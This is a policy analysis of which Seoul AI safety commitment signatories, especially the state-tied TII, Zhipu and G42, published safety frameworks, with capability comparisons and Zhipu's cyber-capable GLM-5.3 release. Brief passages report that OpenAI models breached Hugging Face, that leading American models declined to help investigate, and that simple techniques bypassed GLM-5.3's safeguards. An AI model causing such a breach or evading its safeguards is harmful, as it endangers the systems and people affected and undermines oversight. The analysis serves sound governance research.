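Since August 2023, China's regulator has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. That is stricter than anything the Seoul commitments require of a home government. But the assessment mainly covers content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. Two other official bodies, the standards committee TC260 and the computer emergency team CNCERT, have published a framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding.

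At least one state-affiliated body has tested Zhipu's models for something close to a severe risk. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, reported on fifteen Chinese code-writing models from the Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen families. It rated two of them as high risk, and one concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. Paragraph I describes this kind of outside evaluation, but nothing in the pledge obliges Zhipu to act on it.

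### Whether an owner might be the better check

An owner has advantages over an outside regulator. Abu Dhabi's government needs no law to read the institute's internal test results, replace its managers or stop a release. It would also have to deal with the consequences of a catastrophe, whereas a company's shareholders can lose no more than their investment. A state can also act quickly on organisations it owns. In early 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments, China's central regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. But it is easier for a state to restrict the use of someone else's software than to halt a prized model of its own.

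A government that owns an AI developer also wants prestige and growth from it, and may not think the risks are severe. Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Al Olama said the UAE would not put the brakes on AI. He called the country's position cautious optimism, acknowledged some risks, and said that people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do. He also wants AI companies held accountable, because they call themselves "labs" while seeking revenue like any other business. That reasoning does not obviously apply to a government-owned research institute.

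Even when a state-owned developer's model has passed a strict internal review, outsiders cannot tell it from one that nobody reviewed. Private signatories have the same problem when they check themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute could solve it without any change to the Seoul text by inviting a foreign body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test a Falcon model and publish the results. That would be a stronger check than many private signatories accept, but Abu Dhabi's government would have to allow it.

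## Which signatories published a safety framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. They were eleven of the seventeen private signatories and one of the three state-tied ones, G42. Three cases are very few for a comparison, and the gap between the two groups disappears if American companies are left out.

### Who keeps count

METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, keeps the fullest list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. To be included, a developer needs a document that explains how it will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks through security, safeguards on release and internal accountability. METR applies this test generously. It includes the Canadian company Cohere's framework, which deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and hardly at all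 with catastrophes. METR also says that including a document does not mean endorsing its substance.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, used a stricter test. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six signatories got an F. Six of the original sixteen still had no full framework in METR's December count, so the F grades probably went mostly to developers that had published little or nothing.

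The trackers can disagree about the same company, as with Meta, which METR counts as a publisher but the Midas Project judged to have fallen short. METR's list suits this question better because it covers all twenty signatories, is ten months more recent and involves fewer judgments about quality. Its total also has some outside support, since *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise assesses twelve developers that published after the Seoul summit.

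### The record of all twenty

METR also recorded which of nine common elements each framework contains:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities
- a schedule for testing
- accountability
- a procedure for updating the framework

The last column below counts them.

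| Signatory | Headquarters | Framework by December 2025 | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | 9 |
| Google | US | Yes | 9 |
| Meta | US | Yes | 9 |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | 9 |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | US | Yes | 8 |
| Magic | US | Yes | 7 |
| xAI | US | Yes | 6 |
| Nvidia | US | Yes | 5 |
| IBM | US | Only a summary of existing practices | – |
| Inflection AI | US | No | – |
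| G42 (state-linked) | UAE | Yes | 9 |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | 5 |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | 4 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Only for AI that runs on devices | – |
| Mistral AI | France | No | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute (state-owned) | UAE | No | – |
| Zhipu AI (state-linked) | China | No | – |
| MiniMax | China | No | – |
| 01.AI | China | No | – |

G42 is one of six signatories whose frameworks contain all nine elements that METR checks for. The count measures coverage, not quality, because METR can record an element as present based on a single vague sentence.

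The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, has experts grade AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index, which uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments but that neither had published a framework. Zhang and colleagues write in a June 2026 paper that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, though they seem to rely largely on METR's count. METR's December 2025 list remains the latest record for the Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection, IBM and Samsung.

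The signatories that published frameworks have kept revising them. Microsoft issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026, and METR now lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, but Anthropic still counts as having published a framework.

On this evidence, twelve of the twenty signatories have still published a framework as of late 2026. If the Technology Innovation Institute has published one since December 2025, however, two of the three state-tied signatories have done so, a slightly higher share than among the private ones.

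The December 2025 count also has an advantage over any later one, because an American company that has published a framework since January 2026 may be obeying California's law rather than keeping a pledge. The law had some influence before then, since the governor signed it in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

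### State-tied against private signatories

If only the two Abu Dhabi developers count as state-tied, one of the two published a safety framework, compared with eleven of the other eighteen signatories. If Zhipu also counts, the figures are one of three (33%) and eleven of seventeen (65%).

An exact test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If state ties made no difference, the label "state-tied" would in effect fall on three of the twenty signatories at random. Of the 1,140 possible trios, 56 contain none of the twelve publishers and 336 contain exactly one. A result as low as the actual one would therefore occur in 392 of 1,140 cases, or 34%. The same calculation for the two Abu Dhabi developers gives 65%.

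The sample is too small for almost any result to be convincing. With twelve publishers among the twenty signatories, there is about a 5% chance that none of three randomly chosen signatories would have published. If G42 had not published, there would have been eleven publishers and the chance would have been 7%. If Zhipu counts as private, only two signatories remain in the group, and with twelve publishers the chance that neither would have published is about 15%.

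The test can't rule out a real effect either. Even if state ties cut a developer's chance of publishing from 65% to 30%, at least one developer in a group of three would still publish about two-thirds of the time. The calculation also treats the three as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same few people are behind both Abu Dhabi developers.

### What changes with the criteria

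METR's cut-off is debatable because it excludes IBM and Samsung, which did publish something, but includes Cohere, whose framework says little about the severe risks in the pledge. Requiring capability thresholds, which nine of the twelve frameworks contain, would be a stricter test than METR's. It may also be stricter than the pledge, which lets signatories define thresholds by something other than a model's abilities. It also seems fair to look at the original sixteen signatories alone, because the other four joined three days before the summit that served as the deadline.

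Each row below repeats the one-sided exact test under a different rule. The right-hand side compares signatories by headquarters.

| What counts | State-tied | Private | Chance | US | Elsewhere | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's twelve frameworks | 1 of 3 | 11 of 17 | 34% | 9 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 4% |
| The twelve plus IBM and Samsung | 1 of 3 | 13 of 17 | 20% | 10 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 4% |
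| Only frameworks with capability thresholds | 1 of 3 | 8 of 17 | 58% | 8 of 11 | 1 of 9 | 1% |
| METR's list, original sixteen signatories only | 1 of 3 | 9 of 13 | 30% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 18% |

No counting rule gives strong evidence of a difference between state-tied and private signatories. The strictest rule for content nearly removes the gap because it excludes three private publishers (Naver, Cohere and Nvidia) but keeps G42, the only developer outside the United States that still counts.

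### Country

Whether a signatory published a framework seems much more closely related to where it is headquartered than to who owns it. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. If publishing were unrelated to location, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about 4% of the time.

That 4% deserves some suspicion because the grouping by headquarters was chosen after seeing which signatories had published. Trying five unrelated ways of dividing the signatories gives up to an 18% chance that at least one will produce a figure of 4% or lower. A test that counts equally unlikely gaps in either direction gives about 6%. The pattern also depends heavily on the four latecomers, since the two American ones (Nvidia and Magic) published and the two Chinese ones (MiniMax and 01.AI) did not. Without them, the 4% rises to 18%.

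The gap in publication rates between state-tied and private signatories disappears among companies based outside the United States. All three state-tied signatories are based outside the United States, and one of them published a framework. Of the six private signatories based outside the United States, two published (Cohere and Naver) and four did not (Mistral, Samsung, MiniMax and 01.AI), which is also one third. The numbers are very small, but they give no reason to attribute the gap to state ties rather than location.

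The Chinese signatories Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did not publish a safety framework. Zhipu has state investors, while the other two count as private. The Future of Life Institute also found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments.

Chinese developers may see a Seoul-style document as unnecessary because they already have domestic rules and commitments. The government requires a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, promising safety assessments before release and continued testing afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attribute Zhipu's grade mostly to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own leadership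 on safety. They call its reliance on government guidance for highly advanced AI a strategy of "complete passivity".

Developers have had an example to follow since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published a detailed risk management framework for others to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. But publishing is uncommon among Chinese developers. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen had released results of risk evaluations.

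Outside China, a signatory's home country explains less about whether it published a framework. In both South Korea and the UAE, one signatory published a framework and the other did not. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the most developed AI law of any home government on the list. It has also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits developers to set up a safety and security framework before they put their most capable models on the market. Mistral may therefore have an internal framework, but the Seoul signatories promised to publish theirs.

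### Distance from the leading models

Developers far behind the leading models have an excuse not to publish a framework, which could explain why some signatories didn't. Inflection lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, two months before it signed. 01.AI said in early 2025 that it would stop trying to train the very largest models.

This explanation fits other signatories badly, since Naver, Cohere, Magic and G42 were not among the leading developers either, and all four published safety frameworks. METR offers a template for companies in this position, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*.

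Zhipu and Mistral have the opposite problem, because their models are now strong. In August 2026 Zhipu, also called Z.ai, announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of further testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October 2026 Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, which the company reports is among the top five models in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. In a blind comparison of coding quality that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, professional annotators gave the model 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for GLM-5.3 and 4.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

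Mistral also planned to release the weights only after tests by security companies, vetted partners and state authorities. Both developers were therefore checking for at least one severe risk before release, which is one purpose of a safety framework. But neither had published a threshold, so outsiders could not know in advance what result would have stopped either release.

Neither company had published a safety framework by the summer of 2026, although the commitment fell due in February 2025. Distance may have been a better excuse at the deadline, but it can't explain why the frameworks were still missing in 2026.

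### Size

Company size did not determine which signatories published a framework, although writing one takes staff who understand severe risks and large companies can afford more of them. Samsung and IBM are among the largest signatories, and both published only something narrower. Magic, a small start-up, published a framework with capability thresholds for cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replicating models and biological weapons.

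Lack of money also doesn't seem to explain why some signatories that still train large models haven't published a framework. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, puts Zhipu's market value at $7 billion when it listed in January 2026. Mistral trained its latest model on 3,800 of Nvidia's advanced chips in its own data centres. A document of a few dozen pages would cost either company very little by comparison. Size might still explain why 01.AI and Inflection didn't publish, but both had cut back their ambitions, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of distance from the frontier.

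### Exposure to Western customers and press

Not having a framework hurts a company more if its customers, investors and critics care about it. Both trackers are in English, and most of the public pressure has come from Western nonprofits and journalists. A developer that sells mainly in China and is blacklisted by the US government, as Zhipu is, would gain little from satisfying these critics.

The record gives this idea some support. When the Midas Project announced its grades in February 2025, it singled out Meta, xAI and Mistral. By the end of the year, METR's list included Meta and xAI but not Mistral, although Meta had published its framework before the grades came out. Mistral sells to European companies and governments and gets plenty of press attention, so exposure alone was not enough. IBM also fits the idea poorly, since it has a large Western business but has published only a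 summary. Nobody has measured exposure independently of the outcome, so it is easy to stretch the idea to fit almost any pattern.

The two Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They have the same home government and overlapping leadership, and they made the same promise on the same day, but only G42 published a framework. G42 would hardly have done so if Abu Dhabi's leadership opposed publication in general.

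G42 is more exposed to the West than the institute, because Microsoft is an investor in G42 and the institute has no outside shareholders. The two also differ in legal form, and the institute releases open weights, which makes it hard to promise some of a framework's usual safeguards. With only one developer on each side, the record is too thin to tell which of these differences mattered.

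## The Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI after signing

Neither the Technology Innovation Institute nor Zhipu AI is among the twelve signatories that had published a safety framework by December 2025. The institute's Falcon models have been far behind the leading models since it signed, so most of the pledge has not applied to them. By contrast, Zhipu's GLM models were close to the best in the world by August 2026, when the company delayed publishing one model's weights because of that model's hacking ability.

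### The institute's Falcon models

When the institute signed, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called it a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI. She also said that trustworthiness and safety had to stay at the core of the technology's development, according to Stickings in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*. In the same statement she promised open-source models, a promise that predated the pledge. In February 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) had launched the non-profit Falcon Foundation to promote open-source generative AI and set aside $300 million for future projects.

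The Technology Innovation Institute came closest to the frontier before it signed. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which it ranked just behind OpenAI's GPT-4. That model has 180 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the institute's main language models since then have been much smaller.

| Falcon model | Release | Largest version, in billions of parameters | Among the leading models at the time |
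|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 | GPT-4 |
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 | GPT-4o |
| Falcon Mamba | August 2024 | 7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 10 | OpenAI o1 |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 34 | OpenAI o3, Claude Opus 4 |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |

Size is a crude guide, but benchmark results also put the Falcon models well behind OpenAI and DeepSeek models released at about the same time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Falcon 2 got about 58% of the questions right, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on the same day in May 2024, got almost 89%. In December 2024 the largest Falcon 3 scored about 73%, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weights model from the same month, scored more than 88%. The developers prompted their models differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable,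 but that would hardly account for gaps of 15 to 30 points.

The institute compared Falcon-H1 with models of up to about 70 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its largest version did well against them, a good result for its size. But in the same week Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the company could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's capability thresholds. Nothing suggests that Falcon-H1 was close to that point.

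Falcon-H1R comes closest to being an exception. It solved about 88% of the 2024 problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, which is a very high score for a model with 7 billion parameters. But GPT-5.2 had solved every problem in the 2025 contest a month earlier. The institute also built Falcon-H1R mainly for mathematics, code and similar reasoning, while the Seoul definition requires matching the best models across a wide variety of tasks.

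### Did the pledge apply to Falcon?

None of these models released since May 2024 seems to have been frontier AI as the commitments define it. A much larger Falcon released later in 2026 would need its own comparison.

The institute could therefore argue that it had no obligation, because the text that AGORA archived ties the framework to signatories' "frontier AI models and systems".

Lagging behind other developers is a poor defence, because Falcon 2 came out eight days before the Seoul summit, so the institute already knew how far behind it was when it signed. Either it understood the promise to publish as covering developers like itself, or it accepted a pledge that required nothing of it while British ministers presented it as one of the world's leading AI companies. The first reading is more generous, but it means the institute missed the deadline.

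Still, the breach matters less than a similar one by a leading developer would, because frameworks are meant to prevent severe harm, and a model well behind GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 adds little to what anyone could already get elsewhere.

### Open release and the promise to hold models back

The pledge to protect model weights covers only unreleased ones, so it could apply to a Falcon model still in training but does not conflict with the institute's policy of open release. That policy does conflict with paragraph IV, under which a signatory must not deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold. A developer that offers its model only through its own website can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses these controls if it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)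 points out that users who run an open-weights model themselves can get around such safeguards. The risk from an openly released model is therefore close to what it would be without safeguards, and the only reliable way to control a dangerous model is not to publish it.

Aaraj's two promises are compatible only if the institute makes exceptions to open release. It would need to say which abilities would make it keep a model closed and how it would test for them, which could take two or three pages. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the institute would withhold a dangerous Falcon model or publish it as usual. The question is hypothetical for a model with 10 billion parameters, but it would become practical if Abu Dhabi paid for a much larger one.

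The documents the institute publishes with its models deal with ordinary harms. The Falcon licence is based on the permissive Apache 2.0 and adds an acceptable use policy that forbids illegal uses and several kinds of deliberate harm. The policy could help the institute in court, but it would not stop anyone already willing to commit a crime with the model. The Falcon 2 model card warns that the model may reproduce stereotypes common online and advises assessing the risks before using it in production. It includes no results from tests of whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

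In Computer Weekly, Ray O Johnson, speaking as the institute's chief executive, describes Abu Dhabi's AI research as "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The article says the institute also works on AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks. This research may well be useful, but it is not a public commitment about the institute's own models, and METR's December 2025 list includes no such document from the institute.

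### Zhipu's models and the frontier

Zhipu's decision to sign was more unusual than the institute's. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, and only Zhipu agreed at the time. Zhipu was then a start-up with the third-largest share of China's business market for language models.

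Zhipu AI's releases have since moved close to the frontier. The early comparisons in the table below are the company's own claims. Most come from its first environmental, social and governance (ESG) report (Zhipu AI, 2026), and the GLM-5 comparison comes from Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026). The GLM-5.3 result is from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, as reported in DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

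| Model | Release | Comparison | Who compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | Level with Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) on coding | Zhipu |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Fourth in the world on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes | LM Arena's users, according to Zhipu |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Close to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on programming | Zhipu |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | CAISI |
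| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 60 points on an index where the leader had 63 | Artificial Analysis |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weights model at its release, but still about six months behind the leading American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weights models from January to September 2025.

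GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further, scoring 60 on the Artificial Analysis index against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, it scored 84.5% in Zhipu's own run, slightly ahead of the best American models. It did less well on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% for Anthropic's best model and 76.5% for OpenAI's.

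It seems more sensible to treat GLM-5.3 as frontier AI, at least for cybersecurity, than to apply the Seoul definition literally, which might exclude it because it trails the very best models overall. A definition that excluded a model three points behind the leader would bind only two or three developers at any time, and hardly any of the twenty signatories would have had duties under it. When the deadline passed in February 2025, Zhipu could have argued that its models were not at the frontier, but that argument had become very weak by the summer of 2026.

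### What Zhipu has published about severe risks

Like the other two Chinese signatories, Zhipu had not published a safety framework when Zhang and colleagues presented their study in June 2026. The most detailed safety material it has published is the ESG report its board approved in March 2026.

The report describes an ethics committee that reviews algorithms before Zhipu launches them, internal rules that cover models from development to retirement, a team that attacks Zhipu's systems to find weaknesses, and a three-level plan for responding to incidents. Much of the rest concerns content. Zhipu filters outputs against a list of more than 500,000 sensitive words, gives mainstream media more weight in its training data, and instructs the people who label that data to follow "socialist core values".

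The ethics committee is the kind of internal accountability that paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments calls for, and the attack team matches one of the best practices in their opening statement. The report also sets "red lines" against using Zhipu's technology for lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance that violates privacy, or other unethical purposes.

But these red lines limit what customers may do with a model, whereas a Seoul threshold binds the developer itself. Zhipu says it enforces the red lines through user agreements and technical restrictions, and reserves the right to trace violations. That can work for customers of its online service, but not for people who download the weights, because Zhipu does not know who they are or what they do with the model.

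Test results on severe risks are scarce. According to CAISI, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent, or safeguards against misuse. CAISI ran such tests itself. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without giving a reason. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It also resisted hijacking better than other open-weights models. Zhipu had evidently done some safety work that it could have described in a framework.

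Zhipu was more open about GLM-5.3. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports scores on three hacking benchmarks and states that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The card includes no safeguard tests and does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 is the best available evidence of how Zhipu behaves when one of its models might pose a severe risk. Zhipu delayed the release for two weeks and gave early access only to selected security partners. On the day it announced the delay, Axios reports, the company offered to scan open-source software for bugs and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. It also acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once it released the weights. The weights are now public, and the card shows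 about 410,000 downloads in a month.

Zhipu noticed a dangerous ability, told the public about it and gave defenders some time to prepare, which a signatory that ignored severe risks would not have done. There is also a real case for releasing such a model. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the leading American models had declined to help.

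Still, two weeks is short, and the published model's safeguards seem to have been weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead adopted a lasting restriction, requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks.

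*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about open weights may be exaggerated. American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weights model, never managed the most severe kind of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks. But in Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so the government finding is only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3.

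Zhipu had published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the release broke paragraph IV, and the company could decide after the tests how much risk was acceptable.

### Zhipu's grades

The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu a D- in its July 2026 index, down from a D in the previous edition, and ranked it fifth of nine companies. The index covers evidence up to 3 June, so neither GLM-5.2 nor the delayed release of GLM-5.3 affected the grade.

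| Area | Zhipu's grade |
|---|---|
| Current harms | C- |
| Information sharing | D |
| Safety frameworks | D- |
| Risk assessment | F |
| Existential safety | F |
| Governance and accountability | F |

The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some safety research built into its products. They also found no clear channel for whistleblowers.

Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments, scored almost the same as Zhipu on the index, with 0.87 against Zhipu's 0.88 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Both companies got a D for information sharing, although the Seoul commitments are one of the ten indicators in that area. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the scores give no evidence that signing made Zhipu behave differently from a similar Chinese company. Private ownership did not guarantee a better result either, since xAI and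 Mistral, both private signatories, got an F overall.

### What Chinese rules ask of Zhipu

A national standard from April 2025 describes the security assessment that Chinese developers must pass before they release a public AI service. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covers 31 risk categories, including content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights, and sets criteria for pre-release tests. The standard is recommended, and it does not require tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

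A Chinese standards committee issued emergency guidelines in September 2025 that come closer to addressing severe risks. They sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend monitoring a model's inputs and outputs in real time. In October 2025, China added language on AI risk monitoring to its Cybersecurity Law. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators also require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain frameworks like those in the Seoul commitments.

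Chinese officials and their advisers are paying more attention to these risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control in the government's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change, as models such as GLM-5.2 closed the gap with the frontier.

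### The Chinese industry's own commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024 are the closest Chinese equivalent to the Seoul text. The alliance behind them works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

Zhipu almost certainly signed the Chinese text. Singer writes that it added sixteen companies to those that had made safety promises in Seoul. Since seventeen companies signed it, one must already have been a Seoul signatory, and at that time that could only have been Zhipu.

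It is less clear whether Zhipu also signed the updated version, which the China AI Safety and Development Association presented at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues count five signatories that had not signed the first text. That count would exclude Zhipu if it had signed in December, whether or not it signed again.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
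|---|---|---|
| Official backing | British and South Korean governments | Industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry |
| Testing by attack (red-teaming) | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about abilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds, and steps if a model crosses them | The core of the text | Not a focus |
| Data and infrastructure security | Mainly unreleased weights | More comprehensive |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | Appropriate safety measures |

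Singer argues that the similar wording is good reason to believe the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He suggests that the Chinese text puts less emphasis on thresholds because the government sees AI as a way to boost the economy and doesn't want to seem overly strict after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese one at least mentions open-source models, which matter for both developers in this section. The July 2025 update also asks companies to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse, but neither change replaces a commitment to stop.

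The domestic commitments probably matter more to Zhipu than the Seoul ones. The ministry behind them has influence over the industry, and no comparable authority in China backs the Seoul commitments. Recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company that signs such a text may be preparing for a future law.

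### Why neither developer published a framework

The Technology Innovation Institute has a stronger case than Zhipu AI that the pledge did not apply to it. This probably explains most of its silence, though other signatories far from the frontier did publish safety frameworks.

Lack of resources does not convincingly explain either developer's conduct after signing. The institute belongs to a government that could afford $300 million for open-source AI. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025 and had the staff to write an ESG report of more than forty pages.

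Zhipu prepared that ESG report under the Hong Kong stock exchange's listing rules, soon after its shares began trading there. So the company does publish long documents about its internal controls when an authority with power over it asks for them, but no such authority has asked for a framework on severe risks.

A lack of outside interest in safety thresholds is a plausible explanation for the institute's conduct. The Future of Life Institute's index does not grade it, and developers who download small Falcon models have little reason to ask about thresholds. The explanation fits Zhipu less well, because Zhipu has shown some interest in foreign opinion. It signed in Seoul when other Chinese companies did not, and it was one of only five companies in the index to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. But unlike answering a survey, publishing a threshold restricts what a company may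 release later.

Open release may partly explain why neither developer has published a framework. A framework would require each to say when it would stop publishing model weights. That is awkward for the Technology Innovation Institute, which presents openness as a principle, and for Zhipu, whose popularity abroad rests partly on free models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Meta also favoured open release when it signed, yet it published a framework, so the policy makes a framework harder to write but does not prevent one.

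China's domestic channel of industry commitments and pre-release assessment is the most plausible main explanation for Zhipu's lack of a framework. It would also explain why MiniMax and 01.AI have none, and it fits the reviewers' complaint that Zhipu leaves the most serious risks to the government. It doesn't explain the institute's case, because the UAE had no such commitments or assessment when the deadline passed.

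The domestic channel does not excuse Zhipu either. The company could have turned its existing procedures into a short framework by adding thresholds, using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's document as a guide, and Chinese law does not seem to forbid that. If Chinese regulators start to require thresholds for severe risks, Zhipu will probably publish some quickly, as it did with the ESG report, but more because of the regulators than because of the pledge.

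## What G42's safety framework promises

G42 is the only state-tied signatory known to have published a safety framework. G42 (2025) announced it on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, and linked it to the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration. Under the framework, G42 must restrict or pause a model it cannot make safe enough. But the company's own executives make the judgments leading to that decision. In February 2025, the head of the board overseeing them was also running Inception, the G42 company that built its Arabic language models.

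### Who helped to write it

METR and SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk, advised G42 on drafting the framework. G42 credits them with helping to shape the parts on governance and on reducing risk. METR has since found all nine of its common elements in the framework, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) have scored it for SaferAI alongside eleven others in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The expert advice probably improved the text, but METR's finding is weaker evidence of the framework's quality because METR helped to shape it.

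The February 2025 text seems to be current. By December 2025, METR's list showed revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none by G42. In May 2026, G42 was still offering the document for download without mentioning a new version.

### The capability thresholds

G42 set two capability thresholds, one for biological threats and one for offensive cybersecurity. METR quotes both.

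A model reaches G42's biological threshold if it would enable someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice. It also does so if it helps to design new biological weapons that could do substantially more damage. OpenAI's framework at the time used a similar test, based on a person with about one introductory undergraduate course. Anthropic's was more precise because it set a baseline of what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. G42 set no baseline, so its testers have to decide how much help is too much.

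G42's cyber threshold covers models that automate powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. This is a lower bar than OpenAI's, which concerned well-defended targets. But G42 did not quantify "powerful" or "critical". Magic, a much smaller company, set a more precise threshold, which includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

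METR's comparison lists only biological and cyber threats as covered by G42's framework. G42's own summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions". The company was less careful in its announcement, where it claimed that the framework also had clear thresholds for autonomous decision-making.

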